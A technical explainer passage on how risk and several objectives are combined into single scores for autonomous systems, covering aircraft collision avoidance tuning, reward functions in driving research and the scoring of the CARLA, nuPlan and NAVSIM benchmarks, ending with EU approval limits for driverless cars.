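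Most of these planners limit the risk separately at each moment. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2020) does this for whole formulas, defining the risk of violating an "always" formula as the highest risk at any single moment. This is convenient, but the chance of a violation accumulates over a run. A robot with an independent 1% chance of a violation at each of ten moments meets a 5% limit at every moment but fails in 9.6% of runs. Measuring the risk of the whole run's robustness, as Lindemann and colleagues do for the delivery robot, avoids this problem.

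### Learning from the worst runs

Reinforcement learning can also aim to improve the tail instead of the mean, but this is harder. At the 5% level, 19 out of 20 training runs fall outside the tail, and the system learns little about the tail from them. Many learning methods also work out the value of a decision from the value of the state it leads to, which can fail for conditional value at risk because it lacks time consistency. Akella and colleagues report that some methods find only locally optimal policies, which small changes don't improve but a quite different policy might outperform. One method for robots that can't fully observe their surroundings handles only problems with hundreds of states.

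A simpler option is to train several controllers in the usual way and use the tail only to choose among them. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, do this for a small racing car in a hallway and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They estimate each controller's risk in a simple simulator, then calculate how much higher it could be on a system that behaves somewhat differently. The chosen controller can be no better than the best one in the set.

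Both approaches assume that the distribution of disturbances stays the same when the controller changes, which may not be true around people and other vehicles. If a car always brakes early, other drivers may learn to cut in front of it, and the worst 5% of its runs will then differ from the worst 5% in the simulator. Akella and colleagues list this as an open problem.

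## How are several objectives combined into one score?

The mean, value at risk and conditional value at risk each summarise one metric, but most systems have to do well on several. A collision avoidance system, for example, should prevent collisions without alerting pilots needlessly. To rank designs, or have a computer search for the best one, engineers need to combine the metrics into one number, called a composite metric.

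### Weights set an exchange rate

The usual composite metric is a weighted sum. Each metric $f_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the score is

$$J = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \ldots$$

In the head-on aircraft problem, *Policy Validation* charges 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each change of advisory. The expected cost of a policy is then

$$J = P(\text{collision}) + 0.01 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{number of changes}]$$

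so 100 changes of advisory cost as much as one collision. This exchange rate affects every decision the optimal policy makes. A change of advisory lowers the total cost only if it reduces the chance of a collision by more than one percentage point. In the three-second encounter, the climb advisory cut that chance from 62.5% to 37.5%, which is easily worth 0.01. But if an advisory would cut it from 1.5% to 0.7%, the cheaper choice is to stay silent and accept the 1.5%. That would be absurd for an airliner, but these are textbook penalties, chosen to make the trade-off easy to see.

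Only the ratio of the weights matters. If both penalties were a thousand times larger, every policy would keep its rank.

### The trade-off curve

*Policy Validation* explores other weightings by assigning a penalty of $\theta$ to each collision and $1-\theta$ to each change of advisory, then computing the best policy for many values of $\theta$.

| $\theta$ | Changes that cost as much as one collision | Reduction in collision risk that justifies one change |
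|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11 points |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 point |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.1 points |

Plotting each policy's collision probability against its expected number of advisory changes gives a trade-off curve. With $\theta$ close to 1, collisions are very rare but advisories change often. As $\theta$ approaches 0, the system stops issuing advisories.

The same plot has two curves for the simple policy, one from varying its height limit and the other from varying its time limit. For the same collision probability, the optimised policies need fewer changes of advisory than the simple policy on either curve. This comparison doesn't depend on how many changes of advisory count as equal to one collision. That exchange rate matters only for choosing a point on the best curve.

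Anyone who knows the curve and the chosen design can also work out roughly what exchange rate the designers used, even if they never wrote one down. This works because, on a smooth curve, the slope at the point a weighted sum selects equals the exchange rate.

### How designers tuned a real system

TCAS does not assign explicit weights to collisions and alerts. Its rules and thresholds determine the balance between them, and Katz and colleagues note that the effects of changing any of these are hard to predict. In a 2010 report on replacing these rules, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed a penalty of 1 for a conflict and $\lambda$ for an alert. They expected designers to find relative penalties hard to reason about, so they suggested choosing the $\lambda$ that gives the desired level of safety.

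The successor, ACAS X, has many more penalties. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes large penalties for near mid-air collisions, small ones for issuing an advisory, and others for reversing its direction or requiring a faster climb or descent. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the team went through nine versions in fifteen months to set these penalties. For each version, a computer calculated the best logic for the current penalties, the team simulated that logic on millions of modelled encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones, and experts decided what to change.

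The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS overall, but they issued more climb and descend instructions, which disrupt traffic the most. The team responded by raising the general penalty for an alert and adding a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one. The last version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS and 50% fewer alerts overall. (The paper's abstract gives the overall reduction as 59%.) The risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, was 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS.

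Fewer alerts can also make flying safer in ways that the collision term does not measure. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) reports that TCAS alerts so frequently on approaches to parallel runways that pilots often switch off its climb and descend instructions. A simulation in which pilots always leave these instructions on would therefore underestimate the safety benefit of a system that alerts less often.

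### What a weighted sum cannot find

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of designs that no other design dominates. An exercise in *Policy Validation* gives four policies with three metrics each, where higher is better:

| Policy | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
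| 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 2.8 |

Policy 4 dominates policy 1 because it ties on the third metric and is better on the other two. No other policy dominates policies 2, 3 or 4, so they form the frontier. Choosing among them requires deciding which metrics matter more, but policy 1 can be dropped without that decision.

If all weights are positive, the best design by a weighted sum is always on the frontier, as lecture slides from Charles University point out. But some designs on the frontier don't win under any weights. Suppose three driving programs have these costs, where lower is better:

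| Program | Risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 10 |
| Hasty | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 |

None of the three dominates another. If risk has weight $w$ and delay has weight $1-w$, Cautious scores $10(1-w)$, Hasty scores $10w$, and Middle scores 6 for any $w$. The first two scores add up to 10, so one of them is always 5 or less and beats Middle. An engineer who raises $w$ in search of a compromise will see the choice jump from Hasty to Cautious at $w = 0.5$.

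On a plot of risk against delay, the straight line between Cautious and Hasty passes through (5, 5), and Middle lies on the worse side of it. A car that chose between Cautious and Hasty by coin toss before each trip would average 5 on both risk and delay, which beats Middle. If only averages matter and such a mixture is acceptable, the weighted sum loses nothing useful by excluding Middle. But a regulator is unlikely to approve a car that drives recklessly on half its trips, and then Middle may well be the best choice.

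Other ways of combining the two costs can select it:

| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Cautious or Hasty |
| Least delay, with risk at most 7 | Middle |
| Strict priority for low risk | Cautious |
| Largest product of (10 − risk) and (10 − delay) | Middle |
| Shortest straight-line distance to zero risk and zero delay | Middle |

A computer can also search for the whole frontier before anyone chooses a method. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) did this for the part of ACAS X that warns pilots of nearby traffic before any instruction to climb or descend. The search used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of designs and repeatedly varies the best ones. The resulting frontier showed that the logic needed changing, and the changed logic did better on every objective. Adjusting the weights could not have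 achieved this, because it only moves a design along the existing frontier.

### Limits

When designers set a limit on risk and minimise delay within it, the trade-off between risk and delay changes at the limit. With a limit of 7, a risk of 7.1 is unacceptable however much time it saves, but reducing the risk from 7 to 1 does not improve the score. An optimiser will therefore accept a risk of up to 7 whenever that saves time. Designers who want the score to reward extra safety can also give risk a small weight below the limit.

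The choice of what to limit matters too, since a limit on an expected cost still permits rare, severe failures. Suppose a driving program's impact speed, counted as zero when there is no collision, must average at most 0.01 m/s per trip. Two very different programs just meet this limit:

| | Trips with a collision | Impact speed | Average over all trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 in 100 | 1 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
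| Second program | 1 in 2,000 | 20 m/s | 0.01 m/s |

The first program bumps into things at walking pace, while the second could easily kill a pedestrian. Both programs still average 1 m/s at the 1% level, so a limit on conditional value at risk separates them only below that level. A direct limit on the probability of an impact above, say, 5 m/s would also rule out the second program and be easier to explain.

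Lepird considered using limits to tune ACAS X but decided against it because his team often did not know at the start which limits would be appropriate. If the limits are too strict, no design meets them all.

### Strict priorities

Some objectives seem too important to trade off against others. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule gives a run a violation score, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above it, and for harm to people, the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook ranks the rules. If they form a single ranked list, the better run is the one with the lower violation score on the highest-ranked rule where the two runs differ.

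Strict priority is like a weighted sum in which each rule has infinitely more weight than the rules below it. If the top rule were "minimise the probability of a collision", the car would take an hour's detour to lower that probability by one in a trillion. Ties between paths prevent this. For example, one rule that Censi and colleagues tested requires a minimum distance from a parked vehicle, and every path that keeps that distance scores zero. Lower rules, such as the one that favours a short path, then determine which of those paths is best. Somebody still has to choose the minimum distance, and it has much the same effect as a weight.

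The order of the rules can change which vehicle gets hit. In one simulated test, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 m away, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. It can brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it can't avoid a collision. When all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. The second order might help the manufacturer legally, but it seems worse for the people in the vehicles.

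A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. If it leaves open whether keeping in lane or keeping clear of obstacles matters more, some runs are not comparable, and the manufacturer may choose between them. Rules of equal rank can also be merged with a weighted sum, which reintroduces exchange rates between those rules. NuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. They treat only the top priority of human safety as settled.

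### Products and goal points

If scores between 0 and 1 are multiplied, the total is zero whenever any one of them is zero. Several published driving scores multiply at least some of their parts for this reason. Above zero, however, a gain in one score can make up for a loss in another. A program with a safety score of 0.99 and a progress score of 0.5 gets 0.495, while one with 0.90 and 0.6 gets 0.54. If the safety score is the share of runs without a collision, the second program scores higher even though it collides in 10% of runs and the first in only 1%. This happens because a product depends on relative changes, so a 20% gain in progress outweighs a 9% loss in safety.

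The product should also use scores, where higher is better, rather than costs. Of the three driving programs, Cautious and Hasty each have one cost of zero, so multiplying costs would give both a perfect total of zero, however bad their other cost is.

Another method is to name a goal point and choose the design closest to it. Measured in a straight line from zero risk and zero delay, Middle is 8.5 away and the other two programs are 10 away. If we measure distance by adding risk and delay instead, Middle scores 12 and loses to both. The result also depends on the units. Measuring delay in units a tenth as large multiplies the delay values by ten and makes Hasty the closest even in a straight line. A goal that is too modest can favor a worse design. If the goal were a risk of 7 and a delay of 7, a program that hit it exactly would beat Middle, even though Middle is better on both. Lepird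 also rejected this method for ACAS X, because it was unclear what the goal point should be and even less clear how to measure the distance.

### Weights from people's choices

Lepird chose a weighted sum and inferred the weights by having experts say which of two designs is better. After each answer, his method estimates the weights that best explain all the answers so far, allowing for some inconsistent ones, and picks the next pair to make the next answer as informative as possible.

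These weights apply to the simulated results, such as the rate of near mid-air collisions, not to the penalties inside ACAS X. The optimiser adjusts those penalties until the weighted results are as good as possible. The search was slow because testing one set of penalties took about 20 minutes on 512 computers.

In a small test with two metrics, Lepird began with weights of 0.99 for near mid-air collisions and 0.01 for alerts. The search then concentrated on safety and neglected alerts. After an expert had compared some of the designs, the estimated weights were 0.508 and 0.492. These weights apply to scores that compare each metric with its own target, so they don't mean that the expert considered a near mid-air collision hardly worse than an alert. If the targets were 5 near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters and 40 alerts per 100, then close to those targets the new weights would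 make one near mid-air collision count as much as about 8,000 alerts, and the old weights about 800,000. Readers therefore need to know the scaling to interpret published weights.

For the full system, with twelve metrics, the people choosing came from the Federal Aviation Administration, a European air traffic research programme, equipment vendors and pilots' associations. They compared five designs. Their comments asked for improvements on metrics 3, 4 and 12, if necessary at the expense of metrics 1 and 2, and the estimated weights moved in that direction:

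| | Weight before | Weight after | Average result before | Average result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics 1 and 2 together | 0.30 | 0.15 | Above expectations | Almost unchanged |
| Metric 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| Metric 4 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.464 | 0.427 |
| Metric 12 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

The new weights may not have caused the improvements. As Lepird says, the second search started where the first had stopped, so some improvement was likely anyway. The method also captures only the preferences of the people who were asked, and they did not include passengers.

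### How many crashes do published reward functions permit?

In reinforcement learning, designers usually write the weighted sum as a reward function, which gives the system points at each time step. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated the exchange rates that such functions imply. They reviewed 19 papers on automated driving and studied ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for completing a trip, crashing halfway, or staying parked.

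In seven of the nine functions, crashing halfway earns more points than staying parked. One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced the CARLA driving simulator. It awards 1 point per metre of progress, and on a 1 km route a parked car gets 0 points while a car that crashes after 500 m gets 501. Leaving the lane subtracts 2 points, but according to Knox and colleagues, completely destroying the car subtracts 0.00002, the equivalent of 0.02 mm of progress.

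For the other two functions, we can ask how many successful trips per crash make driving exactly as good as staying parked. Call the total rewards $G_{\text{success}}$, $G_{\text{crash}}$ and $G_{\text{parked}}$. If $n$ successes and one crash earn as much as $n + 1$ parked cars, then

$$n\,G_{\text{success}} + G_{\text{crash}} = (n+1)\,G_{\text{parked}}, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

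| Task | Success | Parked | Crash | Successes per crash | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction (20 m) | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 5 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd (40 m) | −31.4 | −120 | −2,342 | 25 | 1.02 km |

(The distances include the half trip that ends in the crash. For the crash in the second row, the paper prints −515.71, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and so does working back from the paper's own answer of 1.02 km.)

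Under the stricter of the two functions, a program that crashed every 1.1 km would still score better than a parked car. Knox and colleagues estimate that this function allows 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which implies that those drivers crash roughly once every 2,000 km. For the CARLA function to set even that standard, a crash would have to bring the trip's total to about −2 million points instead of +501.

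The exact distances depend on assumptions. The crowd-driving figure, for example, is based on penalising the parked car for 120 seconds of waiting. With 60 seconds, it would be 3.2 km per crash, which is still terrible. One of the seven functions that score a crash above staying parked was written for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. All nine functions also give more points for a completed trip than for a crash, which gives a learning program some incentive to avoid crashing. The low penalties matter most when the program must choose between a risky manoeuvre and waiting.

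Researchers have a practical reason to set low penalties for crashes. Early in training, a program crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a program that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the program behaved acceptably. Their weights therefore reflect what helped a particular algorithm learn and are a poor guide to how bad a crash is. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still finds that researchers give too little attention to designing these functions.

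### Should anyone trade safety for other goals?

A system that people use has to do more than avoid accidents, so a score has to weigh collisions against convenience, even though many people would object to any exchange rate between them. An ACAS X developer told the Flight Safety Foundation that the team could have designed a perfectly safe system that "just alerted [pilots] all the time".

Choosing between two working designs also implies how much weight each objective gets. Suppose a new version of a collision avoidance system would, per million encounters, prevent one more near mid-air collision and add 20,000 alerts. A team that rejects this version because of the alerts has treated a near mid-air collision as less bad than 20,000 alerts, even if nobody stated any weights.

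Holland and colleagues required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every metric. That is a good rule for replacing an existing system, since no objective gets worse, but it did not remove the trade-off between preventing collisions and reducing alerts. The new logic improved on TCAS enough that the team could choose how much of the improvement to put toward each. They used part of it to reduce alerts, although ACAS X could probably have prevented still more collisions with as many alerts as TCAS.

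The objection is more convincing as a warning about errors in the weights. If a weighted sum undervalues crashes, as most of the driving rewards did, an optimiser will favour a design that crashes more if it makes enough extra progress. A limit on severe failures protects against this because it applies even when the weights are wrong. Within the limit, weights are a reasonable way to settle the remaining trade-offs, and testing several sets of weights shows whether the choice of design depends on them.

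Censi and colleagues want priorities that concern safety and liability to be set by regulation after public debate, not by engineers. Lepird left out the names of the ACAS X metrics to avoid putting his sponsor's priorities "on public trial", so outsiders can't judge whether the weights are reasonable. The US Department of Transportation, by contrast, publishes the value it places on preventing a death, which Knox and colleagues give as $11.6 million for 2020. At that rate, reducing one person's risk of death by one in a million is worth $11.60. Because the figure is public, people can dispute it and ask a designer who uses a different one to explain why.

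## What do published driving scores reward?

Researchers compare their driving programs on public benchmarks, most of which use a composite score to rank them. Three common benchmarks are the CARLA Leaderboard, nuPlan and NAVSIM. Each multiplies some components of the score, so that one serious fault lowers the whole score, and then averages the results over many test drives. Because the formulas are public, anyone can calculate how much progress along the route makes up for a collision.

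### The CARLA driving score

CARLA is the simulator in which Lindemann's team tested lane-keeping controllers. Its leaderboard sends each program along routes through simulated towns. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules, define the score for one route as

$$\text{driving score} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is the coefficient for that type.

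| Infraction | Coefficient | Score for a full route with one of these |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.7 | 59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.6 | 63 |
| Running a red light, not yielding to an emergency vehicle, or getting stuck in a scenario for four minutes | 0.4 | 71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80 |

Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic adds up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route, and distance driven off the road earns no credit. (The sample output on the rules page shows a penalty factor of 0.8 for one red light, but the formula gives 0.71.)

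A program that completes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a program that drives flawlessly and stops halfway. If a program has driven 90% of the route without a fault, continuing gives it a higher expected score than stopping as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below 20%.

Each further collision also lowers the score by less than the one before. The first pedestrian collision on a fully completed route removes 50 points, the second 17, the third 8 and the tenth less than 1. The coefficients don't depend on impact speed, so a bump at walking pace lowers the score as much as a fatal collision.

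### When stopping early raised the score

The previous version of the leaderboard, 2.0, multiplied the score by a factor for every infraction, such as 0.5 for a pedestrian and 0.6 for a vehicle. On long routes these factors compounded so quickly that driving further could lower the score. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out where a program should stop. If infractions multiply the score by a factor $I$ per kilometre on average, the expected score after $d$ kilometres of a route of length $L$ is roughly

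$$100 \times \frac{d}{L} \times I^{d}$$

This is highest at $d = -1/\ln I$, however long the route is. For their own program, $I$ was about 0.43, so the best stopping point was 1.2 km into the route. They then made the program stop after about 1.5 km on test routes that averaged 12 km. Its route completion fell from 69% to 11%, but its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10.

The top entry in Zimmerlin and colleagues' comparison scored 6.9 out of 100 and completed 18% of the route distance. They infer that all the good entries stopped early, whether or not the designers intended it. That may be partly because cars got stuck, which also keeps route completion low.

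In March 2025, CARLA introduced version 2.1 because entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their programs. The table compares the two formulas for a program that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route:

| Distance driven | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

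At a steady rate of infractions, the new score always rises with distance, so the repair works, but the second half of this route adds only 1.4 points. The score also still depends on route length. The same program would get 42 on a 2 km route. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different repair, a penalty based on infractions per kilometre. With that penalty, the score would grow in proportion to the share of the route completed, and a longer route would not by itself lower it.

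### The nuPlan score

nuPlan, a benchmark from the self-driving company Motional, starts its tests from recordings of human driving. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe 1,282 hours of recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In an open-loop test, the car follows the recording and the score depends on how closely the program's plan matches what the human did. In a closed-loop test, the program's decisions move the car. Other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car.

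The closed-loop score for one scenario, which lasts 15 seconds, is the product of four multipliers and a weighted average of four other components. Motional's *nuPlan Planning Challenge* gives the details:

| Component | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | Multiplier | 0 after hitting a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or several objects; 0.5 after hitting one object, such as a traffic cone |
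| Drivable area | Multiplier | 0 if a corner of the car is more than 0.3 m outside it |
| Driving direction | Multiplier | 0 for moving more than 6 m against traffic in one second; 0.5 for more than 2 m |
| Making progress | Multiplier | 0 for less than 20% of the human driver's progress |
| Time to collision | Weight 5 | 1 if it never falls below 0.95 seconds, otherwise 0 |
| Progress | Weight 5 | Progress as a share of the human driver's, up to 1 |
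| Speed limit | Weight 4 | Falls from 1 with the size and duration of any speeding |
| Comfort | Weight 2 | 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits, otherwise 0 |

(One of Motional's tables gives driving direction a weight of 5, but its text treats it as a multiplier, as does the paper.)

If the car hits a cyclist, the scenario scores zero, and no amount of comfort or progress can make up for that. But the final score is a plain average over scenarios, and there compensation becomes possible again. Suppose two programs run 100 scenarios and are perfect except for the faults listed:

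| Program | Fault | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| First | Hits a cyclist in 5 scenarios | 0.95 |
| Second | Covers 80% of the human driver's distance in every scenario | 0.9375 |

The first program ranks higher, although it hits a cyclist once every five minutes of simulated driving. It would lose its lead only if it hit someone in more than one of every 16 scenarios. Hitting one cyclist lowers the score as much as braking uncomfortably in eight scenarios. nuPlan selects many difficult scenarios, so the program would probably collide less often on ordinary roads.

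The collision component also depends on who was at fault. A car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind keeps its full score. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) explain in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that nuPlan ignores such collisions because most of the recorded road users can't react. The rule can also count a collision against a car that couldn't avoid it. The recordings contain only what was visible from the original car, so a vehicle can suddenly appear in front of a simulated car that has taken a different path. The progress component makes a perfect score practically impossible for a program that obeys the speed limit, because the human drivers often broke it.

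Some designers build these exchange rates into their programs. Dauner and colleagues' planner, PDM-Closed, generates 15 candidate trajectories, rates them with a close copy of the nuPlan score, and drives the best one. An extended version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. *CaRL* (2025) trained a program by reinforcement learning, changed its reward to match nuPlan's 5:5:4:2 weights, and doubled the amount of training. The program scored 93.9 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 93.1 with reactive traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed in both.

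### NAVSIM and its extended score

NAVSIM uses a similar score to test programs that work from camera images. In version 1, the program sees one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds, and the other vehicles then replay their recorded movements. The formula is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

PDMS stands for Predictive Driver Model Score and is named after the PDM-Closed planner. Its components are no at-fault collision (NC), drivable area compliance (DAC), time to collision (TTC), progress (EP) and comfort (C).

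Version 2 has an extended score, the EPDMS:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The new multipliers cover driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). Lane keeping (LK) joins the weighted average, and two comfort measures (HC and EC) replace the single one.

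Neither version of NAVSIM has nuPlan's multiplier for making progress. A car that stays parked when it should drive off scores zero on nuPlan. Under the NAVSIM formulas, if it commits no other fault, the same car scores 7/12 (0.58) in version 1 and 11/16 (0.69) in each stage of version 2.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues added a second stage in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) because a single plan from a recorded position doesn't test whether a program can recover after drifting off course. Version 1 was also becoming too easy for its scores to separate the best programs. By January 2026, the program in *Driving on Registers* (2026) was close to the human score on that version.

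In the second stage, the program plans again from about a dozen positions near where the human driver was after four seconds, using camera images that NAVSIM's developers generated in advance. Positions closest to the end of the program's first plan get the most weight, and the final score is the first-stage score times the weighted average of the second-stage scores. Good plans from some positions can therefore partly offset a crash from another, even within one scene. A program that crashes from a position with a quarter of the weight and is otherwise perfect scores 0.75.

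Version 2 also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This avoids penalizing a car for briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may also hide real failures, since human driving isn't always safe.

Their leaderboard from March 2026 shows how a program can rank higher with worse safety components. Each cell below gives the first-stage result and then the second-stage result for two programs, out of 100:

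| Component | SimScale | DrivoR |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 99.5, 94.5 | 99.1, 92.3 |
| Drivable area | 99.1, 94.2 | 98.2, 91.6 |
| Time to collision | 99.5, 92.8 | 98.6, 90.5 |
| Progress | 69.6, 75.8 | 75.4, 75.7 |
| Extended comfort (EC) | 28.4, 43.2 | 70.2, 44.7 |
| Final score | 53.2 | 54.5 |

DrivoR, the program from *Driving on Registers*, scores higher overall although it does worse on collisions, drivable area and time to collision in both stages. Its largest advantage is in first-stage comfort, which adds about 5 points to its weighted average for that stage. Better progress adds about 2 points.

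### Do the rankings carry over?

Good results on recorded data don't guarantee good driving once the program controls the car. In Karnchanachari and colleagues' tests, a neural network called UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in the open-loop test but only 0.67 in the closed-loop test with reactive traffic. A simple rule-based program that follows the car ahead went the other way, from 0.30 to 0.76. (It may have had an unfair advantage, because the simulated traffic follows similar rules.)

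The NAVSIM scores match closed-loop simulation scores considerably better than a comparison with the human driver's path does. Cao and colleagues ran 83 planning programs through both the two-stage test, which they call pseudo-simulation, and nuPlan's closed-loop simulation. The correlation between the two scores was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score could be calculated exactly from the other with a straight-line formula.

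This is a good sample size for the field, but the test was fairly favourable to a high correlation. The two scores share most of their components, and both simulations use the same simple model of traffic. The programs were variants of a handful of designs, and some merely hold a constant speed or acceleration. Including obviously bad programs makes a high correlation easier to get. The programs also received exact positions of nearby objects instead of camera images, so the experiment provides little evidence about perception errors.

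Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared NAVSIM version 1 with a more different test. Bench2Drive runs programs in CARLA on 220 short routes with traffic that reacts, and scores them with multiplied penalties like those of version 2.0. They found published results on both benchmarks for eight programs. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the programs, was 0.90 for the whole NAVSIM score. For the components, it was:

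| NAVSIM component | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

These results do not show that progress matters more for safety than avoiding collisions. The Bench2Drive score rewards completing the route, so a link with progress is expected. All eight programs scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there is little difference to rank them by. With only eight programs, the rough 95% confidence intervals are also wide, from 0.5 to 0.98 for the whole score and from −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision component.

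One program, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for slow, overcautious driving. That explanation doesn't fit their data well. The Bench2Drive rules they used leave slow driving out of the main score, and on NAVSIM, SafeDrive made more progress than the two programs that overtook it on Bench2Drive and beat both on every safety component. The cause is therefore probably something NAVSIM version 1 doesn't measure, such as how errors build up over a longer drive. Chance may also have contributed, since the same program's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

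Neither study compares scores with crashes or interventions on real roads, and Cao and colleagues say they don't claim a correlation. For now, a high NAVSIM score is moderately good evidence of a high score in interactive simulation, but a regulator can't use it to determine how often a car will crash.

### One ranking or separate components?

The maintainers have practical reasons for using a single score. Motional offered a $10,000 first prize and needed a winner, so it ranked entries by their average over three challenges. CARLA's maintainers want to make approaches easier to compare. According to a copy of NAVSIM's documentation on Hugging Face, fair comparisons are difficult when projects use narrow metrics or define the same metric differently.

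A shared formula helps only if everyone runs it the same way. According to Cao and colleagues, even a newer version of a software library can change the result. They discourage researchers from reporting the EPDMS on version 1's test scenes without the second stage, but *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (November 2026) still does so. The difference can be large. Wang and colleagues list published EPDMS values of 86 to 90, presumably from a single stage, while the best score on the official two-stage leaderboard in March 2026 was 56.6.

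Wang and colleagues want leaderboards to display the components of the score prominently, since a total can hide how a program trades safety against progress. This seems right, and it takes little extra work because the benchmarks already calculate them. CARLA's output includes the number of each type of infraction per kilometre. Motional also suggests averaging scores by type of scenario. In its example, a program scores 0.9 at intersections but 0.6 in areas where passengers get in and out, so its developers know which scenarios to investigate.

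Bench2Drive also publishes a success rate, the share of routes that a program completes without any infraction. Each route is judged against a true-or-false specification, so good routes can't make up for bad ones in the same way. SparseDriveV2, the highest-scoring program in Wang and colleagues' data, has a driving score of 89 out of 100 but a success rate of 70%.

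## How often may a system fail, and how many trials can show it?

A driving program that breaks a rule on 30% of Bench2Drive's routes can still lead a research ranking, but no regulator would put it on the road. Approval requires a second threshold. The first threshold, such as 50 m of separation, determines whether a single run failed. The second limits how often runs may fail:

$$P_{\text{fail}} \leq p_{\max}$$

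The limit $p_{\max}$ is often so small that showing a system meets it is much harder than agreeing on its value.

### Official limits for driverless cars

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which is in force, covers the approval of fully automated driving systems. It requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote gives an indicative value of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use a different metric if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking in March 2026 but did not change this figure.

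At an average of 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 500 million km in 10 million hours. The indicative rate is therefore one fifth of the rough upper figure for human driving mentioned earlier, one death per 100 million km.

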